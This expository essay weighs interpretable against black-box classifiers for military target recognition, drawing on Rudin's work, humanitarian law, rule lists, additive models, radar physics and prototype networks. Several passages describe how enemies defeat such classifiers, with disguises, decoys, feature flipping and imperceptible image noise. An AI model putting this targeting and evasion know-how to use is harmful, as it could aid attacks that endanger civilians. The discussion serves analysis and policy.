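# Interpretable models versus more accurate black boxes in weapon systems

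## What is an armed force choosing between?

Armed forces use software to recognise possible targets in camera images, radar returns and other sensor data. The software uses a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. Engineers can build a classifier that a person can follow from input to output, or one so complex that nobody can. Many people expect the complex one to make fewer mistakes. The dispute is over whether a force should give up some accuracy for a model that its own people can follow.

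Suppose an army wants software that sorts vehicles filmed from a drone into military and civilian. A contractor offers two classifiers. One adds up points for a handful of features that anyone can check in the picture (a turret, tracks, a gun barrel, overall length) and returns "military" when the total passes a set mark. The other is a deep neural network, which passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers that engineers have fitted to example images. The army tries both on 1,000 pictures, half of them of military vehicles and half of civilian ones. The points model gets 920 right and the network 940. (The figures are invented, but the situation is not far-fetched.)

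Raw accuracy is the share of all test cases that a model classifies correctly, here 92 per cent for the points model and 94 per cent for the network. If each is the best model of its kind, the accuracy gap is two percentage points. Raw accuracy combines two different mistakes. A false positive is a civilian person or object classified as a military target, and a false negative is a military target classified as something else. Suppose the points model flags 450 of the 500 military vehicles and leaves 470 of the 500 civilian ones unflagged. It then has a sensitivity (the share of real targets flagged) of 90 per cent and a specificity (the share of non-targets left unflagged) of 94 per cent. The network flags 480 of the military vehicles and leaves 460 of the civilian ones unflagged, for a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. The network is more accurate overall but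 marks ten more civilian vehicles as targets, so nobody can judge the harm to civilians from the size of the gap alone. Designers can shift this balance by changing the threshold at which a model returns "military". The philosopher Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that a force acting in good faith will set its systems to keep false positives down and will accept more false negatives in exchange.

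### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for any person to understand and for a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. The difference matters to a military buyer. A defence ministry with enough money or leverage can insist on a contract that lets it see the code, but access doesn't make a complicated model understandable. An engineer who has all of a network's parameters still cannot, in practice, follow how they turn a picture of a lorry into the output "military".

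An interpretable-by-design model avoids the difficulty because its makers constrain its form from the start, so that a person can follow how it computes its output. Rudin thinks no more specific all-purpose definition is possible, since what counts as readable depends on the field and the reader. She describes a spectrum from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together, as in the points model above, to models with a single light constraint, such as that the output must rise whenever one particular variable rises. An army that asks for "an interpretable model" would therefore also have to specify who will read it (a test engineer, a lawyer, a drone operator with only seconds to read it) and what that person needs to find out from it.

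Vendors can also offer to keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the network's output that a separate method produces afterward. An armed force that accepts this offer is still choosing a black box. For images, the explanation is often a heat map showing which parts of the picture most influenced the result. Because a separate method produces the explanation, it may not match what the network computed. Rudin's case against relying on explained black boxes starts from this possible mismatch.

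Interpretability also differs from predictability and reliability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) describes a predictable system as one that does what people expect it to do. A reliable system performs its task correctly time after time. A black box may be both predictable and reliable under the conditions in which engineers tested it, and an interpretable model may still often be wrong.

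### Weapons that pose no such choice

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Under that definition, which Wood takes from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense, armed forces have had such weapons for decades, and most of them contain nothing opaque. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the kind of radio emissions that radar stations and jammers give off. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works from a few measured quantities. The control system checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the point under defence, and whether its speed falls within a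 set band, which the crew can adjust by hand. The gun engages only objects that meet all three conditions.

SIPRI found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement. Since the 1970s, the recognition software in such systems has compared a target's signature with a library of templates and found either a match or no match. It often recognizes tanks by their shape and height, and submarines by their sound. Wood considers explainability irrelevant for these weapons because they have no hidden reasoning to explain. The soldier needs to be able to predict when the weapon will work properly and when it will not.

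A readable rule can still be crude. The robotic sentry guns in SIPRI's survey could detect a human being but could not tell a civilian from a soldier. False detections rose sharply in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Forces could accept these limits largely because they used the software to assist a human operator or in places where they expected few civilians.

### Where learned classifiers come in

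The choice arises when engineers fit a model to examples instead of writing the rule themselves. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, attribute the pressure to do so to two military aims. Armed forces want to act faster than their opponents, and they want weapons that keep working when jamming cuts the radio link. Both aims lead them to automate harder tasks, such as classifying and ranking targets, and to use automation in more difficult surroundings. In a city, for example, a weapon's sensors pick up only part of the scene, other people and machines are acting in it, and it changes while the software is still computing. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that such tasks and surroundings force developers towards more opaque models, though Rudin would dispute that step.

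In 2017, SIPRI reported that machine learning for target recognition was still confined to experimental research, although it was an obvious way to get software to tell a tank from a school bus. The obstacle was uncertainty about how a learned model would respond to distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the data it was trained and tested on. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a report from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, listed neural networks among the advances behind newer target recognition. In the spring of 2026, Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* listed automatic vehicle recognition among the kinds of AI in military use, along with guidance that takes a drone to its target after the link to the pilot fails.

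Learned recognition has come closest to replacing the human choice of target when it guides a weapon over the last stretch of its flight. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, says that in earlier Russian and Ukrainian drones an operator often picked the target and software only steered the drone into it. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone that seems to have worked differently hit a wall near a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* relays the findings of a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. People had launched the drone towards that filling station. Software running on a minicomputer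 that sells for a few hundred dollars then selected the exact aim point, using a model trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building and never reached its target.

The evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and part of it is weak. As Rzeczpospolita points out, the absence of a control antenna does not prove that software chose the target, since a drone can follow a preprogrammed route. The better evidence comes from the computer's unencrypted memory, where investigators found terrain images and code that listed the classes of object to attack.

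From that list they learned what the drone would look for, but not how the model recognises a propane tank in a picture, which is the part a black box obscures. No one has shown that a misclassification killed the three people. Someone had sent an explosive drone with propane tanks on its target list to a filling station in a city, and an interpretable model with the same list would presumably have attacked the same tank. Local defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition, in effect creating distribution shift on purpose. Ukraine has tested a fully autonomous system of its own against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

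Learned classifiers are also used in decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Monocle describes Israel's Gospel and Lavender as systems that sift intelligence to generate and rank targets for strikes. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in early 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes that pace partly to AI-assisted systems. It averages more than one target every minute and a half, though many teams were presumably working at once. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Little is public about what kinds of models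 these systems use, but UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, named the "black box" nature of military AI as a technological risk in a 2025 submission to the UN.

### The legal rules in brief

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack and how. Four of its rules bear on the choice of classifier. Distinction requires a force to direct its attacks only at combatants and other military targets, not at civilian objects or at civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Precautions require an attacker to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Weapon review is a check, before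 a state adopts a new weapon, on whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of states that have joined the protocol.

None of these rules mentions interpretability, but lawyers have begun to ask whether a process can count as discriminating between civilians and combatants when nobody can explain its outcome. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with this question.

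### Who makes the choice, and when

The person who uses a weapon seldom has much say in what kind of model it contains. The developer decides that early, when picking a method and gathering training data, and may do so out of habit. Rudin observes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related complaint that most people who use machine learning never try an interpretable model. If the developer in the example had chosen by habit, the army would have seen only the network and had no choice to make.

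The buyer, usually a defence ministry or its procurement agency, is best placed to require bidders to supply the best interpretable model they can build and to test it on the same data as the black box. Without that second model, nobody can measure an accuracy gap, and the claim that interpretability reduces accuracy on the task remains a guess. Weapon review also happens at about this stage, while the state can still send the system back.

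Commanders receive a weapon after its model has been chosen. They can decide where to use it, whether a person must approve each strike and, if the design allows, which kinds of object it may attack. They can also decide not to use it, but they cannot make a black box interpretable just before an operation. Kwik and Van Engers similarly divide the legal duties into those that arise during development, before deployment and after deployment, and they urge states to build in interpretability during development.

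All this assumes that the model stays the same after the review. Most AI systems do, because they learn from a fixed set of training data. A system that keeps learning in the field can drift from the model the reviewers approved, so a force that bought one would have to keep retesting it, and perhaps revisiting the question of readability, for as long as it stayed in service.

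## Why does Cynthia Rudin reject explained black boxes, and does her argument reach weapons?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has worked on models for hospitals, courts, lenders and an electrical grid. She gives five arguments against using a black box with a post-hoc explanation for decisions that can badly damage someone's life. One is that she thinks people who choose an interpretable model usually give up no accuracy. The other four concern what goes wrong when people keep the black box and try to explain it. Her examples come from bail hearings, medicine and air quality, not war, although she lists a Pentagon research agency among her funders.

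Rudin's argument about accuracy matters most, because if black boxes made far fewer mistakes, a hospital or an army might reasonably accept poor explanations of them.

### The claim that nothing is lost

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She allows that some tasks may need a black box, but says she has yet to find a high-stakes one that does. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, roughly a table in which each column (age, speed, number of past arrests) is informative by itself. She argues that once someone has prepared the columns sensibly, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better on such data than short lists of rules.

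Her own example comes from New York City, where she helped to predict failures in the electrical grid. The data were a mess of free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the team ran different algorithms on one fixed version of the data, their performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The significant improvements came from reading the results, correcting the data, discovering false assumptions about how the data were produced, and refitting the models. The team's most accurate predictors were sparse models, which use only a few features.

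She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm, fitted to records from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

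This comparison is weak evidence that three rules could match a deep network. As Rudin herself points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers, from the company FICO, told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead built an interpretable model, which won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on the FICO data.

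### A chart with no data behind it

To show how widespread the belief in a trade-off is, Rudin reprints a chart from a military programme. In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, invited proposals on explainable AI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. The chart placed deep learning at the accurate but obscure end and decision trees at the readable but less accurate end. Rudin objects that the chart was not produced from data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network.

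That last doubt is reasonable. In their survey of the field, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the 1984 algorithm with a recent one on a classic test problem. The old algorithm grew a tree with 16 end points that classified 69 per cent of the test cases correctly. The recent one grew a tree with only nine end points that got 73 per cent right. Someone who had tried only the old algorithm would have blamed decision trees for the lower accuracy.

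DARPA did not present the chart as a measurement, though. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's slides for a meeting with bidders, labels the explainability axis "(notional)". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, later call the chart a "notional graph" and write more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek's later presentation about the programme, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, shows the trade-off again, still marked as notional. The chart's lack of data doesn't prove that there is no trade-off, but a procurement officer who wants to justify a black box will need other evidence.

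DARPA's call also invited work on interpretable models, and its examples included rule lists that Rudin had helped to develop. DARPA described such techniques as more explainable "even if their performance is less than optimal", an assumption Rudin disputes.

### What her critics say

Two theoretical papers qualify the claim that the trade-off is a myth. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on which models the engineer may choose from. It shows how each possible relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so a trade-off is possible but not certain. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

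Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can match the best model overall on a fixed set of vehicle pictures but cannot beat it. Whether it does match depends on the task. Rudin expects near-ties to be common because, when data are limited, many different models usually reach almost the same accuracy, and such a large set probably includes an interpretable one. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one that accurate for a particular weapon.

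In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues put the claim more carefully, writing that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when one considers the full process of turning data into knowledge. The ranking argument assumes that the data stay fixed, so it does not apply to this qualified claim. If engineers read a model and discover that half of the "civilian" pictures are mislabeled, they can correct the labels, and the next interpretable model may beat a black box fitted to the uncorrected ones. But a rival team could then fit a new black box to the corrected pictures. In New York the sparse models still performed better, though nothing ensures that they would elsewhere.

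Rudin and colleagues also concede in the survey that accuracy almost always falls as a model becomes sparser, particularly when the model is already extremely small. This doesn't contradict their view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, because they don't equate interpretability with sparsity. They have good reasons, since using only five pixels would not make an image classifier readable, but part of the dispute then becomes about what counts as interpretable. An army that demands less of a model before calling it interpretable can more easily say that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy.

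*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) revisits an exchange between the statistician Leo Breiman, who thought that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac. Hoadley reported building models that were both accurate and readable by combining medium-sized decision trees with additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. The paper adds that newer credit data show a similar lack of trade-off. Hoadley's report carries some weight because his models had to work in a business, but this evidence is again about loan records.

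### Does the accuracy claim hold for targeting?

Some military data resemble loan records. A radar track, for instance, can reach the software as a short list of quantities such as speed, height and heading, each meaningful by itself. Rudin's argument applies almost unchanged to a classifier fitted to such a list.

Camera images are different because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin and colleagues concede that neural networks currently have the advantage on images, sound and text, but they argue that the network itself can be interpretable, for example by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples. Rudin's main example is a network of this type that identifies birds in photographs, and she describes such networks as about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But a sparrow in a clear photograph is presumably easier to identify than a half-hidden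 lorry in thermal video. An operator would also learn less from such a network than from a points model. The operator could see that the network matched a shape to a stored turret, but could not follow the whole calculation behind the match.

Many targeting tasks mix the two kinds of data. DARPA asked bidders for test problems that combined structured records with images and video, because intelligence analysts work with such combinations. Evidence from credit scoring may support using an interpretable model for the records while leaving open whether to use one for the video.

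The New York method would also be hard to repeat in war. It depended on returning to the data repeatedly, and an electricity company eventually finds out which cables failed. A force that destroys a lorry at night may never learn what was in it. If its software classifies a military lorry as civilian, so the lorry isn't attacked, probably nobody will record the mistake. Meanwhile, the enemy repaints, hides and replaces vehicles. Engineers can do much of the refining beforehand, on test ranges and with captured equipment, but they have to guess what conditions the model will face in the war.

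Yet a lack of feedback is also a reason to want a model that people can understand. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A vehicle classifier could acquire a similar fault if most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in desert. Engineers who can follow the model have a chance of finding such a fault before anyone uses it, rather than after the wrong people have died.

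Test scores are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Rudin and colleagues describe a case from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases in the test sample inflated a model's reported performance. An army would inflate its scores in the same way if it tested on obvious cases such as tanks and bicycles and left out pickup trucks. In war, then, interpretability seems less likely to raise accuracy over successive rounds than it did in New York, but the case for reading the model before its first use seems stronger.

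### Can an explanation make up for a black box?

Suppose a black-box network really is more accurate than an interpretable model on some imaging task, and the army keeps the network and adds an explanation. Rudin argues that such an explanation, by which she means a second model meant to reproduce most of the network's behaviour, cannot be fully faithful. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, the army could use it instead of the network. So the two must differ on some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the network in one case out of ten.

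Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS makes no separate use of race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate scores computed from the other two. An explanation of a targeting model might likewise cite the road a vehicle was on when the model had used the vehicle's shape.

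The argument is conclusive only against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A partial explanation, such as "changing the vehicle's colour never changes the output", can be true of a network, but it can also leave out what the user most needs. Rudin's example is the saliency map, a heat map that shows which parts of a picture the network used but not how it used them. She prints two for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one marking the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, which reassures the viewer without good reason. An operator who sees a bright patch over the back of a lorry cannot tell whether it counted as evidence for a rocket launcher or for a removal van.

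Rudin does allow explanations some value, writing that even an explained black box would have exposed the fault with the X-ray machine's label. That seems right, and it suggests that an explanation's value depends on who uses it. A test engineer with several weeks can treat an unreliable explanation as a lead and check it, while an officer who must approve a strike in the next minute has no time to check it and can only believe it or ignore it.

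### What the commander knows and the model doesn't

People who make serious decisions usually have information that the software lacks. COMPAS, for example, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to combine this with the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many of them don't know the score leaves it out. With a black box, they have no good way to work out how much the extra information should change the result.

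Commanders face this problem constantly. Suppose one hears that farmers are moving tracked machinery along a road this morning. With the points model from the drone example, she can see that tracks add to the total and can discount them. If a network returns "military, 94 per cent", she can't tell how much of the 94, if any, depends on the tracks. Of the arguments in Rudin's paper, this one seems to transfer best to decision-support systems, where a person has both the recommendation and time to think about it. It applies less once an autonomous weapon is in flight, because nobody is then combining the model's output with other information. The commander has to use her knowledge beforehand, when she decides where and when to launch. A readable model still helps at that point, because she can see that a road full of tractors is a bad place to use the weapon.

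Rudin's remaining argument is that an explained black box makes the decision process so complicated that people make mistakes. She notes that if 1 per cent of the entries on the 130-item COMPAS questionnaire are wrong, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. (The figure is nearer three-quarters, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ is about 0.73.) Sensors feed much targeting software directly, so typing errors should matter less there, except where people keep lists of targets by hand. Her other complaint, which applies to weapons as it stands, is that when an explained black box goes wrong, engineers have two models to troubleshoot and may not know which is at fault.

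### Enemies who read the model

Some defenders of black boxes say that secrecy stops people from gaming them. Rudin replies that if people can game a model, its designers probably built it badly. When a credit score really measures creditworthiness, people who work to raise their score become better borrowers. This reply assumes that people can change the score only by changing the thing it measures. A tank crew can lower a targeting model's score by throwing a tarpaulin over the turret, which leaves the tank just as well armed. Rudin's reply still applies to a crew that saws off the gun barrel to lower the score, because that disarms the tank, but disguising the tank is easier.

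Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that short rule lists are fragile in this way. If each rule in a list tests a single yes-or-no feature, an adversary who can flip one feature in each case can raise the error, and the guaranteed increase grows with the number of positive cases in the data. For a targeting model, the positive cases would be the military vehicles.

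The theorem doesn't show that black boxes resist attacks better. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider and more complex networks tended to be more vulnerable, and other work in which attacks devised against one model often succeeded against another. An enemy may therefore be able to attack a model without having its code, even if nobody can interpret the model. The Ukrainians who propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks didn't need to understand a network's calculations to try it, though it is unclear how well the sheeting works.

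A force can also keep an interpretable model secret, because only its own engineers, lawyers and commanders need to read it. The secret lasts until someone recovers a copy from a wreck, as investigators recovered a target list in Zaporizhzhia. After that, a short list of rules is easier to exploit than a network's millions of parameters, although an enemy with a working copy of the network can test disguises until one works.

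Hsu and colleagues propose keeping a stock of models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features, and switching to another after detecting an attack. On the COMPAS data, more diverse collections of small decision trees were more robust to attack. They also leaked more about the training data, because each extra model an outsider sees makes the data easier to reconstruct. An army could limit the leak by keeping its spare models at home, but it would still have to notice the attack, which again raises the problem of feedback.

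### Two proposals for policy

Rudin is hopeful that better methods and training will remove most of the obstacles to interpretable models. The exception is money. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers were able to copy out three rules, and she sees no way round this except through policy. She makes two proposals:

- For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when there exists an interpretable model "with the same level of performance".
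- Organisations that introduce black boxes must report the accuracy of interpretable modelling methods.

She considers the reporting duty the weaker of the two, but thinks that it might have a similar effect.

The ban doesn't cover cases where the black box really does perform better. In the invented trial of the two vehicle classifiers, the network's raw accuracy was two percentage points higher, so the ban doesn't apply, and it doesn't determine whether that lead is worth the loss of a readable model. The ban also doesn't specify which measure of performance has to match. A buyer who cared most about specificity would have judged the points model better. A vendor might also escape the ban by not trying to build an interpretable model. Building one can take considerable computing time and expertise, and a model nobody has built is hard to cite as an alternative.

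The reporting duty suits defence procurement better because it applies whatever the size of the accuracy gap and obliges the vendor to try building an interpretable model. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make vendors try honestly. When a weapon is classified, few outsiders could criticise the attempt, so a ministry would probably need to commission the interpretable model from someone other than the firm selling the black box.

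Rudin and colleagues later argued more broadly that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models "if possible" rather than explained black boxes. They think interpretability is probably unnecessary where humans can verify or modify a decision afterward, but that exemption could hardly cover a strike. Their principle doesn't require the interpretable model to perform as well as the black box. But because they also hold that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, they don't say how much accuracy a user should give up when it does. Their general formula for fitting an interpretable model includes a constant that sets how much accuracy to trade for interpretability, and users can choose its value. In her earlier paper, Rudin gives an example in which the engineer would sacrifice 1 per cent of training accuracy to make the model one term shorter. An army would have to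 choose its own figure and work out how many of the extra mistakes would involve civilian vehicles.

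## How do interpretable-by-design classifiers work?

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer tries in order until one applies. It is the most direct example of giving weight to readability in a classifier's design. Rule lists, points systems and additive models all need inputs that already mean something, such as speed and height. An image classifier has to find its own features first, and people usually can't follow that step, even in an interpretable design.

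### Rule lists, trees and points

Here is an invented rule list for tracks on an air-defence radar:

1. If the speed is above 1,500 km/h, the output is "military".
2. Otherwise, if the track follows a published air route above 6,000 metres, the output is "civilian".
3. Otherwise, if the height is below 100 metres and the speed is above 250 km/h, the output is "military".
4. Otherwise, if the track points at the defended site and the speed is above 700 km/h, the output is "military".
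5. Otherwise, the output is "civilian".

The list classifies a crop-spraying aircraft at 20 metres and 200 km/h as civilian because it meets none of the first four conditions. Line 3 wrongly classifies a rescue helicopter flying low at 270 km/h as military. A reviewer who knows what flies in the area can spot this problem by reading line 3 and send the list back before the mistake happens.

In practice a computer would write the list, from recorded tracks whose identity people already know. Rudin and colleagues give the formula for decision trees, which branch on one question after another and end in "leaves" that hold the outputs. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, so each line counts as a leaf. The computer searches for the list with the lowest value of

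(share of tracks misclassified) + C × (number of lines)

Suppose there are 1,000 tracks and C is 0.005. A five-line list that gets 30 tracks wrong has a value of 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.055. A sixth line that corrected four of those mistakes would raise the value to 0.026 + 0.030 = 0.056, which is worse, so the computer would leave it out. A sixth line that corrected ten would lower the value to 0.050, so the computer would keep it. With C at 0.005, a line therefore has to correct more than five tracks in every thousand to be included. The user also chooses how to count mistakes, and an army could count each false positive as ten mistakes.

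Finding the best list is hard. Older methods choose one question at a time, starting from the top, and never go back to fix a bad choice. Newer ones search for the best tree as a whole. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues reported that the newer methods could handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes, but that the time often grows exponentially with the number of features. Engineers have to turn speed into many yes-or-no features, such as "above 250 km/h" and "above 260 km/h". If they include too few cut-offs, the search can miss the best one.

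Points systems, like the vehicle model in the first example, should use small whole numbers, because people find it easier to add 5 and 6 than 5.3 and 6.1. If engineers fit decimals and round them afterwards, two strong cues worth 5.3 and 6.1 barely change, but a dozen faint cues worth about 0.3 each all become zero, although together they may matter. Some newer methods search over whole numbers directly, and intensive care units use a seizure score built this way. A plain points system also scores each cue separately, so it cannot give extra weight to a combination. Long tubes on a lorry may be drainpipes, and a lorry with a raised bed may be a tipper, but tubes on a raised bed suggest a rocket launcher. A tree can capture this by putting both conditions on one branch.

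A person can check the whole calculation in any of these models by hand, but can't tell from the model whether its inputs are right. If the radar puts the helicopter at 90 metres when it is really at 190, the rules will produce a bad output even though every step is readable. For an input such as "has a turret", a person or another system must first determine whether there is a turret.

### Additive models

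A cut-off treats an aircraft at 99 metres quite differently from one at 101. Additive models replace the steps with curves. Their general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is one feature, each f is a curve that the computer fits for that feature alone, and β₀ is a starting value. E[y] is the predicted chance that the track is military, and g converts that chance to a scale on which the contributions add up (usually the logarithm of the odds). Suppose the starting value is −3 and a track gets +1.5 for its speed, +2.5 for its height and +1 for its heading. The total is 2, which corresponds to a chance of about 88 per cent.

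An engineer can plot each curve and read off how much a given speed adds to or subtracts from the score. A coloured grid can show any term for a pair of features. The engineer can also force a curve to rise steadily, or look for bumps that make no sense. Rudin and colleagues recount a medical case in which patients with asthma fared better than those without, possibly because hospitals gave them better care. An air-defence model could easily show a similar oddity. If a force recorded most of its military tracks on night exercises, the curve for hour of day would peak at three in the morning, and an engineer would see the peak in the plot and question it.

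It is easy to read too much into the curves, though. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* that when features are correlated, the weights in a linear model no longer adequately show what each feature contributes. The same is true of curves. If nearly all the fast aircraft in the training data also flew high, training could produce a model that relies on speed, height or some mixture of the two, and all these versions would fit the data about equally well. The plot shows only the version that training produced. The arithmetic for each track is still exact, but the plot gives little reason to trust the model when something fast and low appears.

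### Radar echoes and the physics of scattering

A raw radar echo is a string of measurements that mean little one by one. Physics can turn it into features. When the radar's wavelength is much shorter than the vehicle, the echo is close to a sum of echoes from a small number of points, called scattering centres. In simplified form,

E(f) ≈ Σᵢ Aᵢ (f/f₀)^αᵢ e^(−j4πf rᵢ/c)

where f is the radar frequency, f₀ a reference frequency, c the speed of light, rᵢ the distance to point i and Aᵢ the strength of its echo. The exponent αᵢ depends on the local shape. It is about 1 where flat plates meet in a corner, ½ for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere. Engineers fit these numbers to the echo and get a short list, perhaps a strong corner near the front of the vehicle and a curved surface two metres behind it. They can then compare the list with lists from known vehicles, or feed it to a rule list.

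Rudin and colleagues count the laws of physics among the constraints that can make a model interpretable. Here, each number in the fit is supposed to describe something on the vehicle, so an engineer can measure a captured launcher and look for the corner. An operator would learn much less from a table of exponents.

The fit can still mislead an expert. A wave that bounces inside an open hatch comes back late, so the list may place a scattering centre where there is no metal. Two different lists can fit the same noisy echo about equally well. An enemy can also put out cheap metal corner reflectors as decoys, and the formula will describe their echoes correctly. If engineers feed both the list and the raw radar image into a neural network, the output may depend very little on the list, however good the physics is.

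Nobody has an equation for identifying a turret from the pixels of a camera image, so the classifier has to learn the features from examples. Interpretable designs differ in how they make the learned features visible.

### Networks that compare parts of pictures

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the bird-identifying network that Rudin uses as her main example. They call it a prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, paid for part of the work. Chen and colleagues also trained the network to tell apart 196 models of car, which is nearer to an army's problem. Applied to lorries, it would work like this:

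1. An ordinary image network converts the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe that part of the picture.
2. The model has a store of prototypes. Each is the same kind of list of numbers, taken from a patch of a training picture, such as the launch tubes on a known rocket launcher.
3. For each prototype, the model computes the squared distance d² to every cell and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant. The closer the match, the higher the score. The model keeps only the best-matching cell.
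4. It multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the output.

In one bird picture, a woodpecker's head scored 6.499 for similarity to a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 for similarity to a stored wing. The network had ten such prototypes for each species.

During training, the computer adjusts the image network so that it places patches near prototypes of their own class and far from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training picture of the same class. The stored patch that the officer sees is therefore the one whose numbers the model used in its calculation, which distinguishes this design from a post-hoc explanation. A last round of fitting pushes the weights between each prototype and the other classes towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such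 as "this isn't a bus, so it is probably a launcher".

An officer can check where each match lies in the picture, which stored patch it matches and how many points it adds. If the stored patch shows the hangar behind the launcher, an engineer can remove it. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest patches to a background prototype usually come from several different classes, so the computer can prune such prototypes automatically. Rudin and colleagues mention that removing bad prototypes may leave one class with more prototypes than another, which biases the model. They also describe video, which most drones send back, as an open problem for this kind of model.

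The officer can't see what makes two patches match, though. It might be the outline of the tubes, their colour, or the way the light falls on them.

### Matches that people would not make

The display can mislead people unless the patches to which the network gives a high similarity score also look alike to people, and vice versa. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using ProtoPNets they had trained on the same bird pictures.

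In one experiment, researchers took a picture of a bird that the network had classified correctly and whose head it had matched to a stored head. They then added faint noise designed to move the match to the wrong place, changing no pixel by more than about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before, while still naming the right species.

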